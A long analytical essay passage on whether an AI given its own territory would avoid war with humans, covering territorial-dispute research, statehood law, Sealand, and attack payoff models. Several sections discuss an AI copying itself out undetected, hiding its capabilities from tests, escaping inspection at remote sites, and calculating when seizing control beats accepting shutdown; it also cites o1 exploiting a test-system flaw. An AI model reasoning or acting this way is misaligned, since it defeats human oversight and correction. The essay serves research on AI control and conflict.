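Giving the AI land might prevent one kind of war but cause another, over the land itself. *Territorial Disputes and the Probability of War, 1816-1992* (Vasquez and Henehan, 2001) compared disputes over territory with disputes over policies and over governments. After accounting for the period and whether the states were major powers, it generally found that territorial disputes were more likely to lead to war. A review by Paul Hensel and Hein Goemans, cited by the defence and foreign-policy outlet War on the Rocks, found that 85 percent of fatal militarised conflicts between states since 1945 involved territory. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Grounds for Hope* attributes between one-quarter and three-quarters of all wars to territorial disputes, depending on the method, and notes that states will fight even over land with little intrinsic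 value.

So a barren site isn't necessarily safe. But these numbers don't show that a party without land becomes more likely to fight when it gets some, because every state in the data already has territory. They are better evidence about disputed land than about land in general. Pairs of states are likely to have fought at least one war if more than a quarter of their disputes have been over territory, and much less likely to have done so below that level. Vasquez has also argued that neighbours who settle their borders can live in peace for a long time even if they keep quarrelling about other things.

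An AI would want land that its previous owner had formally given up. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867, and a government today could likewise cede an uninhabited island by treaty. If the AI occupied the island without such a treaty, or bought it through a front company and then declared independence, it would begin with a territorial dispute.

Land can also make its holder stronger, so a deal over land may shift the balance of power that made the deal acceptable. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has an advantage in the next war. For an AI, cheap energy, minerals and a deep harbour would matter more than hills. Humans could more safely hand over land without these resources, but it would be a much worse place for the AI to build a power station.

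Another weakness is that software can cross even a well-placed border unnoticed. Schelling's water's edge works because a landing is unmistakable. An AI that sells services to Earth sends data across its border every second, and most of it will be harmless. If some of it contains a copy of the AI, humans might not find out for months, if ever.

The two sides could try a rule as simple as "no gas", which Schelling thought worked in the Second World War because "some gas" would have raised endless questions about how much and where. The AI might promise to run only on its own chips and to send out answers, never copies of itself. This rule is clear in principle, but it can guide both sides only if each can tell when the other has broken it, and a copy leaving the territory might be harder to detect than a gas attack. The AI would have a similar problem if humans hacked its network, because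 it might not know whether the intruder was a government or a private hacker.

### Could an AI count as a state?

A state has legal protections that an occupier of land lacks, including a right to territorial integrity under the United Nations Charter. Lawyers deciding whether a territory is a state usually begin with the Montevideo Convention, which the United States and other American countries signed in 1933. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

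Population is the most obvious obstacle. The treaty sets no minimum, and Nauru and Tuvalu are states with only around 10,000 people each. But it was written with human beings in mind, and it is hard to see how to count an AI that can go from one copy to a million within a day. Human residents could meet the requirement if they really lived there, but a few maintenance workers on short contracts probably wouldn't be enough.

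A remote AI would do better on the requirements of territory and government. A state's borders don't all have to be settled, and an AI that controlled every door, generator and drone on an island would govern it more completely than many governments govern their countries. Its capacity for foreign relations would depend partly on its independence and partly on whether other states were willing to deal with it.

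The closest thing to a trial run is Sensay Island, which McBride describes in *He declared a new country governed by AI*. Dan Thomson, a technology founder, says he acquired the island, which is in the Philippines, in 2025. He then declared it a micronation, to be run by a council of chatbots modelled on Winston Churchill, Nelson Mandela, Sun Tzu and others. Thomson says about 12,000 people have registered an interest in becoming residents, but the only person living there is a groundskeeper. He also says he holds a lease and development rights, though he did not respond to a request to confirm the documents. Even if he does hold them, a lease only lets him use the land, and the island remains under Philippine sovereignty.

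Human staff also have to carry out the council's decisions, though Thomson expects the chatbots to hire contractors themselves one day. An AI with its own machines could carry out its decisions itself, which would give it a much better claim to be a government than Sensay's council has, but it would still lack a people.

Under Article 3 of the convention, a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition. Many lawyers accept this, but an unrecognised state can sign few treaties and call on few allies. Membership of the United Nations requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it, and then a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly. Zero One's failed application in "The Second Renaissance" is quite realistic.

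### Antarctica, the Moon and the open sea

Goldstein's example of a site, Antarctica, would need a change in the law. Seven countries claim parts of the continent. Article IV of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty preserves those claims, but nothing the countries do while the treaty is in force can strengthen them, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. No state claims Marie Byrd Land, a large sector. A micronation called Westarctica claims most of it, but no government has recognized that claim.

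An AI would not have signed the Antarctic Treaty, but the treaty's parties, which include every major military power, promise in Article X to make appropriate efforts to stop anyone from acting against its principles. The parties may also send observers to inspect any station at any time, and a later protocol bans mining other than for scientific research. These rules would suit an AI even less. The treaty also bans military bases and manoeuvres on the continent. An AI might like that ban, but it would not need sovereignty to benefit from it, because it could run inside a research station that belonged to one of the parties.

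The law is stricter on the Moon. Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars nations from appropriating any part of it by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means. Article VI makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. Article VIII lets the state that registers a space object keep jurisdiction and control over it.

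Together, these articles mean that a data centre launched from Earth to the Moon would remain under the authority of a human government, which would have a duty to supervise the AI and would probably be responsible for its actions. The registration could also protect the AI, because another state that attacked the base would be attacking an object registered to, for example, France or Japan. Machines that the AI built on the Moon from lunar material would be a harder case, because the drafters of the 1967 treaty did not consider automated factories.

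An AI wouldn't have to buy territory on the open sea from anyone, but it would have little sovereignty there. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines an island as a naturally formed area of land that stays above water at high tide. Under Article 60, artificial islands don't have that status and have no territorial sea of their own. Within 200 nautical miles of a coast, only the coastal state can build or authorise one. Further out, states are free to build artificial islands, but under Article 89 no state can validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas.

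An AI on a floating platform would therefore need the backing of a human state, or have to hope that nobody objected. States sometimes succeed by building before others accept their claims. China has built runways on reefs in the South China Sea, and they remain there even though American warships sail past to challenge its claims. But China already had a navy and a seat on the UN Security Council when it built them.

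### Sealand and HavenCo

One group tried to protect computers by putting them in a self-declared country at sea. During the Second World War, Britain built a fort on a sandbar about 12 km off its east coast, in what were then international waters. Paddy Roy Bates, a former army officer, occupied the abandoned fort in 1967 and declared it the Principality of Sealand. The following year, an English court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a shooting incident there because the fort lay beyond the three-mile limit. Bates treated the ruling as proof of Sealand's independence.

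No state recognized Sealand. In 1978, a court in Cologne heard a man's claim that he had lost his German citizenship by becoming a citizen of Sealand. The judges decided that a man-made platform was not state territory and that the people connected with it were not a nation with a shared life. Later that year, armed men seized the fort and took Bates's son prisoner. Bates recaptured it by helicopter and held one of the attackers, and West Germany sent a diplomat to get the man released. Bates claimed that the visit amounted to recognition, but West Germany disagreed. In 1987, Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 nautical miles, an area that includes Sealand.

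HavenCo set up there in 2000 as a *data haven*, where customers could store data beyond the reach of governments. Michael Bates, the son of Sealand's founder, had bought a dormant British company and renamed it, so HavenCo was registered at Companies House and had a registered office in England. Ryan Lackey, one of HavenCo's founders, left in 2002 after disagreements with the Bates family about how to run the business. HavenCo stopped operating in 2008 without explanation, and an attempt to revive it around 2013 did not last.

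Sealand has survived for almost sixty years, mostly because governments tolerate a place that doesn't matter to them. In the attack rule, both *S* and *F* are close to zero for Sealand, so even a small loss is enough to deter people from attacking. An AI that could resist humans would matter much more to governments, so Sealand's survival is weak evidence that they would tolerate one. When armed men did take the fort, no ally came and the Security Council did not meet, so the Bates family had to retake it themselves.

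The quarrel inside HavenCo may be just as relevant. Customers who wanted to escape ordinary governments came to rely on one family, and had no higher court to appeal to when the family and the company fell out.

### What recognition has been worth

Recognised states have been much more likely to survive since 1945 than before. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal writes in *State Death* (2007) that about half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, many because a neighbour conquered them, and that such conquests have become rare since the Second World War. She attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council authorised force, and a coalition restored Kuwait's government within seven months. Kuwait's oil and American interest in the region also helped, so it is hard to say how much the norm achieved by itself.

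The norm protects the existence of a state better than it protects the people who run it. Fazal argues that when powerful states could no longer easily annex a country, they more often replaced its government. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 and overthrew Saddam Hussein, but Iraq kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations.

This difference matters greatly for an AI because, if the AI is the government, a change of government destroys it. Its island could keep a flag and a vote in the General Assembly after a human administrator had taken over and switched off the computers. Recognition, like an ocean, therefore protects the AI's land better than it protects the AI. In the attack rule, recognition would mainly deter attackers who want *S*, the resources, and do less to deter those who want to remove *F*, the future danger.

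Recognition by other states has also failed to prevent attacks on feared weapons programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, although Iraq was a long-standing member of the United Nations. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but the reactor had already been destroyed.

Other governments might also be slower to defend an AI state than they were to defend Kuwait. Small countries support the norm against conquest partly because they could be next. An attack on a machine may not worry them in the same way, and if every government feared the AI equally, none would have much reason to punish the attacker. Recognition would protect an AI more if human governments were divided and some valued it as a partner against the rest. That would be dangerous for humans, since the AI would have a reason to keep them divided.

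### Legal persons and host states

An AI could have legal rights without being a state. Companies are legal persons that can own property and sue, and a legislature could in principle give an AI the same status. So far, lawmakers have done more to rule this out than to allow it. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not propose a law to make them so. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that rules out personhood for artificial intelligence, and Utah followed in 2024. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The announcement drew publicity but did not make clear what rights the robot had.

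An AI without legal personhood can't own an island. A human or a company has to own it for the AI, and a court can order that owner to shut the machines down. Legal personhood would solve part of this problem within one country, but that country's legislature could revoke it. Statehood would free the AI from that legislature's authority, but the AI and its customers would then have no shared court for their contracts.

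A compromise would be to rely on the protection of an existing state. Estonia, which suffered a wave of cyberattacks in 2007, wanted to keep its government running even if it lost control of its territory. In 2017, it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of essential databases in a data centre there. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian part without permission, much as they may not enter a foreign embassy. People call it a *data embassy*, although its protection comes from its own treaty rather than the rules for ordinary embassies.

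A remote AI might seek similar terms from a small country with a spare island. The host would keep sovereignty over the land and promise not to enter the site, perhaps in exchange for rent or computing. This arrangement avoids the problems with population and recognition. An attack on the site would also be an attack on a recognised state, which may have allies. Other humans might find the arrangement reassuring because a human government would keep some responsibility for what happens there.

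But Estonia, unlike the AI, can complain as one state to another if Luxembourg breaks its promise. The host could also invite other governments to inspect the site or cut its cables. And a recognised host doesn't always deter attackers. The Amazon data centres that Iran hit in the Gulf were all in recognised states with close American ties.

### The example with recognition

In the earlier example, humans gained 4 by attacking an AI on a remote island, at a cost of 20. Suppose recognition adds 5 to that cost, because some governments would impose sanctions on the attacker or help the AI:

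0.4 × (20 + 40) = 24, against 25 + 0 = 25

With recognition, attacking leaves humans worse off, but only by 1. If humans came to think the AI's future strength was worth 43 to them instead of 40, the left side would rise to 25.2 and attacking would again leave them better off.

Recognition could easily cause such a rise. A state has a right to defend itself, and it can buy weapons, make alliances and turn inspectors away. To keep the benefit, humans would probably want to recognise the AI on conditions, such as inspections and a ban on copies outside its territory. The AI might accept these if recognition made it less afraid that humans would shut it down. Less fear would also lower the value of *F* in its calculation and give it less reason to attack them.

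An AI with a host state depends almost entirely on that state for its safety. Suppose the host's allies and citizens raise the cost of an attack to 30. If the host stands by the AI, the attackers' chance of success stays at 0.4 and they lose 6 by attacking. If the host gives in to pressure and lets the attackers cut the power, their chance might rise to 0.9 and the cost fall to 5. They would then gain 49, far more than in any version of the example so far.

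## Whether moving away removes the cause of conflict

Borders, recognition and host states help an AI withstand attacks. A more hopeful argument for moving away is that nobody would want to attack it, because humans and an AI that live in different places and use different resources may have little to fight over.

### The case that an AI would just leave

Earth's water and weather damage machines, which is partly why archeon preferred the Moon, and an AI doesn't need air or soil. The asteroid belt has rock and metal, and getting them into space from there takes little energy. An object must reach about 11.2 km per second to escape Earth, but only about 0.5 km per second to escape Ceres, the largest body in the belt. The energy required rises with the square of the speed, so lifting a kilogram off Earth takes nearly 500 times as much as lifting it off Ceres.

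Several writers conclude that AIs and humans will end up living in different places. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) saw no reason for violence between them, because humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet while AIs can live anywhere. In *The Limits to AIs*, Ugo Bardi starts from a 1934 experiment in which two species of single-celled animals shared a flask and a food supply until one died out. He thinks humans and AIs are now competing for land in a similar way, but only until the AIs find better energy in space. After that, a boundary like the treeline between forest and grassland would separate them.

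Matthew Barnett makes a related argument in the discussion under his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), which is about legal rights for AIs, not sending them away. He accepts that AIs will find it easier to harm humans as humans become a smaller part of the economy, but argues that AIs will also have less reason to, because humans will get in their way less. He compares humans in that position to hunter-gatherers, who almost never obstruct anyone's plans today but would if they ran the world's major governments.

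The earlier history of hunter-gatherers is less comforting. Farmers and settlers took most of their land, often without seeing them as much of a threat, and many remaining groups live in deserts, rainforests and Arctic regions that farmers didn't want. Barnett considers a similar worry, that AIs might treat humans the way humans treat wild animals when they clear forests for other reasons. He thinks humans would do better than animals because they can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. AIs might also want a norm that protects weaker agents, since each could one day be weaker than its successors.

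Barnett made these points in reply to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who had argued that many AIs could gain from a pandemic among humans. In Byrnes's example, an AI's human partners are mismanaging a contract, and the AI could expect to double its wealth if they caught a disease and died. The example assumes that the AI and the humans share an economy, so it applies less to an AI that has left for the asteroids than to one that has moved to an island and still does business with humans.

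### Earth and space at once

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI wouldn't necessarily leave Earth alone, because it could use Earth's resources as well as those of space. They compare this to how humans treat chimpanzees. Humans have plenty of land elsewhere, and many actively protect chimpanzees, but others still cut down the forests because they want the wood and the land as well.

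This is a good reply to Bardi. Trees can't grow above the treeline, but an AI that preferred space could still run mines on Earth. If it began on Earth, it would probably use those mines first because they would be closer, just as humans mine iron ore in Australia even though asteroids contain plenty of metal.

### How small a share Earth is

Sunlight spreads out in all directions, so at Earth's distance *d* from the Sun it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

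πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this comes to

(6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is still around 174,000 terawatts, nearly 9,000 times the energy that humans use.

In a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber cites Earth's tiny share of the Sun's light as a reason to expect that AIs will expand into space. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky uses the same share to argue that expansion won't save anyone. He imagines a superintelligence building a *Dyson sphere*, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. If it left a hole for light to reach Earth, it would lose 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could collect. The same proportion of the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth,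 about $170 billion, would be $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will give you $77.

Leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight reaches Earth may be a smaller sacrifice for an AI than keeping the sphere from overheating the planet. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, calculates that life on Earth could survive only if the sphere were larger than Earth's orbit, and that even then it would warm the planet. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. To keep Earth habitable, an AI that wanted much more power would have to cool the planet or stop building. If that meant giving up even 1 percent of the Sun's output, the AI would lose about 22 million times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight.

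Earth also holds a much larger share of some other resources. It has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, while the asteroid belt has roughly a 2,500th of Earth's mass. The belt weighs about a billion times as much as the steel humans make in a year, so it could meet an AI's ordinary industrial needs almost indefinitely. But Peters's partial sphere would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, more than 50 times the mass of the belt and more than the mass of the Moon. An AI with plans on that scale would have to take planets apart, and Earth is the largest rocky one.

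### Why the same number leads to opposite conclusions

People who expect the AI to leave compare Earth with everything else it could have, and conclude that Earth isn't worth the trouble. Yudkowsky compares what the AI would give up by sparing Earth with what it would get in return. If it doesn't care about humans, it would get nothing, so even a tiny sacrifice would be too much.

The AI would have reason to attack only if Earth's resources were worth more to it than what it would lose by taking them. Both amounts could be tiny, so even a small loss would be a reason not to attack if the gain were smaller. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the essay makes roughly this point. Humans would fight back, other AIs might stop trusting an AI that preyed on weaker parties, and the AI could get almost the same raw materials elsewhere.

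A defender of the essay answered that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone with engineered diseases or microscopic machines before anyone had time to respond, so *C*, the cost of attacking, would be close to zero. The critic expected the world to have built defences against such attacks by then. They therefore disagree mostly about *C*, not about the size of the solar system. The critic has the better argument if the AI is moderately powerful, and Yudkowsky does if it is highly powerful.

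Other readers complained about the choice of Arnault, who has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77 in the example. His donations don't support the argument that Yudkowsky is attacking, because Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and the size of his fortune doesn't explain which ones he picks. But they do show how little an AI would have to care about humans to spare them. Some commenters wanted Yudkowsky to address the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that superintelligences might care about humans slightly. One also noted that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is easier to grant than a random gift.

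But a little care may not be enough to keep humans alive. As another commenter put it, an AI willing to spend a dollar on your survival won't save you if your air, food and shelter cost more. The resources required depend on what the AI has to preserve. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared just enough to supply this energy would keep people alive, but not necessarily on a planet with forests and oceans, and perhaps not in a way they would choose.

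### Limited and unlimited goals

An AI with a limited goal can reach a point where it has no use for more resources. For example, an AI whose goal is to keep a particular set of machines running on 10 gigawatts gains nothing from an eleventh. An AI with an unlimited goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can always use more. The case for separation is therefore much stronger when the goal is limited.

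Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that all of an AI's goals would be limited. Most people stop wanting oxygen once they have enough to breathe, but they also have wishes that can never be fully satisfied, and one such wish makes the whole set unlimited. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could use extra energy to check that the car was still red and to stop anyone from repainting it.

Yudkowsky adds that companies have little reason to build a contented AI. If one escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its maker would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start the program and got the answer. This is evidence of persistence, but the task had a definite end, so it doesn't show that the model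 would seek unlimited resources.

An AI with an unlimited goal also wouldn't necessarily risk everything for a little more. Suppose an AI values every unit of energy equally and would lose all it has in a failed attack. If it runs on 10 gigawatts on an island, and victory would give it the 20 terawatts that humans use, attacking is worthwhile at any chance of success above about 1 in 2,000. If it already collects all the Sun's output except the part that reaches Earth, victory would add only 4.5 parts in ten billion, so attacking isn't worthwhile if the chance of losing everything is higher than that.

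On these assumptions, an AI with an unlimited goal has the strongest incentive to attack while it has few resources. Access to space could make it safer to live with, but only after it had gained plenty of resources there, and a small island wouldn't have the same effect. If the AI valued additional energy less as its supply grew, it would be less reckless on the island, though it could still want more.

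The same calculation shows why the threat humans pose to an AI may matter more than the resources they use. If an AI held nearly all the Sun's output, even a one-in-a-billion chance of being destroyed by humans would give it a stronger reason to attack than wanting their sunlight would. An AI with a limited goal would also have a reason to remove that threat. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans with no interest in competing with the AI could still build a rival superintelligence that did.

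An AI could also harm humans without attacking them. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models planets like Earth whose energy use keeps growing exponentially. The energy all ends up as heat, whether it comes from sunlight, nuclear power or fossil fuels, and the planet could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. An AI that kept growing on an island would still warm the atmosphere it shared with humans, even if both sides respected the border. On the Moon, most of its waste heat would escape into space.

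### When an independent AI could leave humans alone

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that humans can't rely on being useful to an AI that may one day need nothing from them. He considers the objection that such an AI could leave humans alone. He agrees that if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything humans have, they would stop benefiting from it but be no worse off than before it existed.

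Moving away doesn't remove the cause of conflict if the AI wants what humans hold, and it would if its goals were unlimited. A remote AI with money to spend wouldn't have to start a war, because it could outbid people for land, energy and materials. Even if it never sent a machine across its border, it might make food or electricity too expensive for many people elsewhere.

Mohseni, also replying to Barnett, agrees that if humans only care about what they can consume, they take few resources to satisfy and an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm them. But many humans would also want to be able to correct the AI. Correction could stop the AI from reaching even a limited goal, so it would have to care about those humans to some degree. An AI that leaves for the asteroid belt could give humans all the land and energy they want, but they would probably lose the power to correct it.

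### What humans might want from the AI

Humans can want both Earth and space as well, so separation also has to reduce what they would gain by attacking. On the remote island in the earlier example, humans gained 4 by attacking. Suppose the AI moves to a barren site and holds little that humans want, so that *S*, the value they would seize, falls from 20 to 5:

0.4 × (5 + 40) = 18, against 20 + 0 = 20

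Attacking now leaves humans worse off by 2. The AI hasn't become harder to defeat, but it has become less worth robbing.

A barren site isn't enough to lower *S*. A data centre on bare rock may still be full of advanced chips, and its power station may be worth more than the island. *S* falls only if humans can't use the equipment, can't carry it away or already have plenty of their own. If the AI later finds valuable minerals there, *S* rises again.

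The result also depends on *F*, the future danger. With *S* at 5, attacking becomes worthwhile again once *F* rises above 45, only 5 more than before. Humans who don't want the AI's property might still attack because they fear how the AI will use it.

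## Growth out of sight and the case for attacking early

Humans might attack a remote AI that has threatened nobody and owns nothing they want, simply because they expect it to be much stronger in a few years. Political scientists call this a *preventive attack*. A *pre-emptive attack*, by contrast, is an attempt to strike first when a fight seems about to start anyway. Jack Levy defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. He prefers to treat the preventive motive as one cause among several, because a war that would not have happened without it may have had other necessary causes too.

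### Why a promise doesn't help

Suppose humans and an AI share a pot worth 1 each year for two years. A war in the first year would decide who gets both pots and destroy a fifth of them. Humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning now, but only a 10 percent chance next year. A war now is worth

humans: 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44

AI: 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.16

If humans and the AI split each pot 0.8 to 0.2 instead, humans would get 1.6 over the two years and the AI 0.4, so both would do better than in a war. But next year the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 0.2, and humans could keep at most 0.28. Even if the AI handed over the whole pot this year, humans would get only 1 + 0.28 = 1.28, less than the 1.44 they could expect from attacking now.

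The AI can promise to accept 0.2 next year, and it may even mean it. But nobody could enforce the promise, and humans know what the AI could demand once it was stronger. Fearon points out that the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack or suspect its rival of greed. He suggests that Russia in 1914 might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it wouldn't push too hard in the Balkans once its army had grown, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

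With only two years, handing over the first pot is a large bribe, which is why the example needs such a drastic fall in the humans' chances. Over ten years, a fall from 90 to 50 percent is enough. A war now would be worth 7.2 to humans, and the best peace they could count on would be worth 6.4. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general version. If both sides care enough about the future, a preventive war follows when

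Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of victory and *d* is the share of the pot that war destroys. When war destroys a fifth, the shift has to exceed 25 percentage points. When it destroys only a twentieth, as it might at a remote site, a shift of little more than 5 points will do.

The rising side usually wants to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the models of Fearon and Powell predict this, but that it is hard to reconcile with Germany and Japan, which went to war in the Second World War while they were weak but rising. A growing AI would mostly want time, and a remote site is a good place to get it, so humans have a reason to worry about a quiet AI. The AI may also have a reason to strike early if it figures out that humans are about to attack.

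Peace is also harder to keep when a surprise attack gives an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell treats this as a shift in power too, because a side that holds off gives the other the chance to strike first. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, no peaceful division is stable when striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%. Distance reduces the advantage of striking first with landing craft or drones, but not with cyberattacks.

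### How fast an AI might grow

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts of power towards AI. Researchers have found that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, so developers can make them more capable by spending more. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also start to improve AI systems, so that each gain speeds up the next.

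The sudden jumps are the most disputed of these. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of them come from how researchers score the tests, because giving no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady progress look abrupt. But even steady progress can have sudden effects in war. Almost disabling a missile-warning system achieves little, so a slight improvement that lets an AI succeed may change the balance of power.

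The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Goldstein on speed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the longest tasks a model can complete at least half the time, judged by how long they would take a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's later estimate of the doubling time, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), is closer to four months.

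None of this measures military strength. A remote AI would also have to build power plants and obtain chips, which takes much longer than updating software. Still, METR said in May that its tasks could no longer reliably measure anything above 16 hours, even for models that companies let it test.

Some deals would themselves shift power, as handing over useful land can. In Goldstein's examples, allowing an AI to improve itself a little makes it a little stronger, and accepting an off-switch under human control makes it weaker.

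### Defences that look like preparations

An AI that only wants to be left alone still has to defend itself, and humans would see the defences. Jervis (1978) described the general problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*: much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that Jervis used this to show how states with compatible goals can still end up at war.

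The dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when preparations for attack look the same as preparations for defence. It is worst when both are true. Trenches, for example, are easy to recognise as defensive because they can't be used to invade a neighbour.

A remote AI could easily be in that position. Radar that warns of incoming aircraft can also guide weapons. Interceptor missiles and attack missiles need much of the same industry. A factory for repair robots could probably build other robots. Backup copies on foreign servers protect the AI from being destroyed in one strike, but they would also be ideal for launching a digital attack. Even cutting the undersea cables, an almost purely defensive act, would leave humans wondering what the AI was hiding.

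The AI might choose defences that are useless for attack, such as burying its computers or spreading its generators across the island. These would only partly reassure humans because, as with the hardened base earlier, protection against retaliation makes it less risky for the AI to start a war.

The security dilemma also assumes that both sides would be content if they felt safe. If the AI does want Earth's resources, humans who see its radar as a threat are not mistaken. The preventive problem is harder to escape in one respect, because it remains even when each side knows exactly what the other wants.

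### Space as a military position

A territory on the Moon would make this worse. Daniel Deudney, a political scientist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that whoever controls the space around Earth could strike and dominate the planet. He also warns that the techniques for diverting an asteroid from Earth could steer one towards it.

Whoever is higher up has a physical advantage. An object needs a speed of about 2.4 km per second to escape the Moon, and Earth's gravity would speed it up to about 11 km per second by the time it arrived. Each kilogram would reach the top of the atmosphere with roughly 20 times the energy needed to launch it, or about 14 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Small rocks would burn up on the way down, and a large one might take days to arrive, so this would be a poor weapon for a surprise attack, though it could still be a good one for threats.

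In Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), lunar colonists rebel with the help of a conscious computer and bombard Earth with rocks, using a catapult built to ship grain. An AI that sold metal to Earth from the Moon would need a similar launcher, and humans couldn't tell from the launcher alone whether the AI would later use it as a weapon.

So a lunar base might both lower the humans' chance of success and raise *F*, the future danger. It might also give the humans a deadline, because attacking would be easiest before the AI could launch anything large.

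### What humans could still see

When an AI runs in an ordinary commercial data centre, the utility knows how much electricity it uses, suppliers know how many chips they have delivered, and technicians walk past the machines every day. A remote AI that ran its own power plants would have no utility to report on it, and if it made its own chips, there would be no deliveries to count.

The AI could not hide everything. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so a satellite with an infrared camera could probably find a large data centre and roughly estimate its size. The Moon has no clouds or forests to hide buildings, and NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed parts of the surface at about half a metre per pixel. Activity also stands out more in an empty place. Ten cargo ships at an uninhabited island are easier to notice than ten more at Rotterdam, and one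 island may be easier to watch than copies of the AI on rented servers in thirty countries.

But heat and buildings reveal much more about how much computing an AI has than about how the AI uses it. If better software doubled what the AI could do with the same chips, the infrared picture would not change. To learn more, humans would need to test the system or examine its internals, which in practice means having inspectors and instruments on site.

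Distance makes inspection slower and riskier. Inspectors who suspect a hidden laboratory in a city can get there within hours. They may have to wait for good weather to reach an Antarctic island, or for a rocket to reach the Moon. Once there, they would depend on the AI for power and perhaps for air, so it might be able to hold them hostage.

### Why capable systems may hide

Mohseni has two results about the period when an AI is becoming independent of humans. Suppose humans have a tolerable arrangement with the AI today and can still stop its development. They will stop it if the deal they would get from a stronger AI is worse than what they have now. The more independent the AI is about to become, and the more it could hurt humans in a conflict, the more likely they are to stop it. They may do so even when letting it continue could have left both sides better off. A binding promise about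 the later division would prevent that waste, but it has the same flaw as the promise in the two-year example.

Partial goodwill doesn't always protect an AI. In Mohseni's worked example, humans halt an AI that cares moderately about them more often than one that doesn't care at all. The moderately caring AI treats them better today, so they have more to lose from a change. They let an AI continue only when its concern for them is very strong.

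The other result is that if humans would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable, such an AI gains by looking less capable. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI and tests would catch it hiding 30 percent of the time. Hiding is then worthwhile as long as the effort lowers the AI's payoff by less than 70. If hiding is worthwhile, and highly capable systems are rare enough that humans let an AI continue when the tests detect nothing, every highly capable system hides its ability. Even the well-meaning ones hide, because they can't help humans once they have been halted.

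Humans can therefore learn almost nothing from a weak test result, and catching an AI hiding doesn't prove that it is hostile. For this reason, Mohseni advises against a rule that halts AI based on capability alone, and notes that researchers have already made language models underperform on purpose in tests.

A remote site probably lowers the chance of catching a system that hides. If tests caught it only 5 percent of the time, hiding would be worth up to 95. Humans would also lose a mild way to halt it. They can stop a company's training run with a court order, but stopping an AI that owns its power station might require an embargo or a bombing.

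### Trust or strike first

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would do better by seizing control than by leaving humans able to shut it down. In the model, the AI earns a fixed reward in every period it runs. It can either accept a constant risk of shutdown or take a one-off loss to seize control and remove that risk permanently.

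Suppose the AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the previous one's, and humans have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period. Submitting is then worth about 50 periods of reward, and a takeover is worth 99 minus whatever reward the AI loses in carrying it out. The AI gains by taking over unless it would lose more than about 49 periods of reward in doing so.

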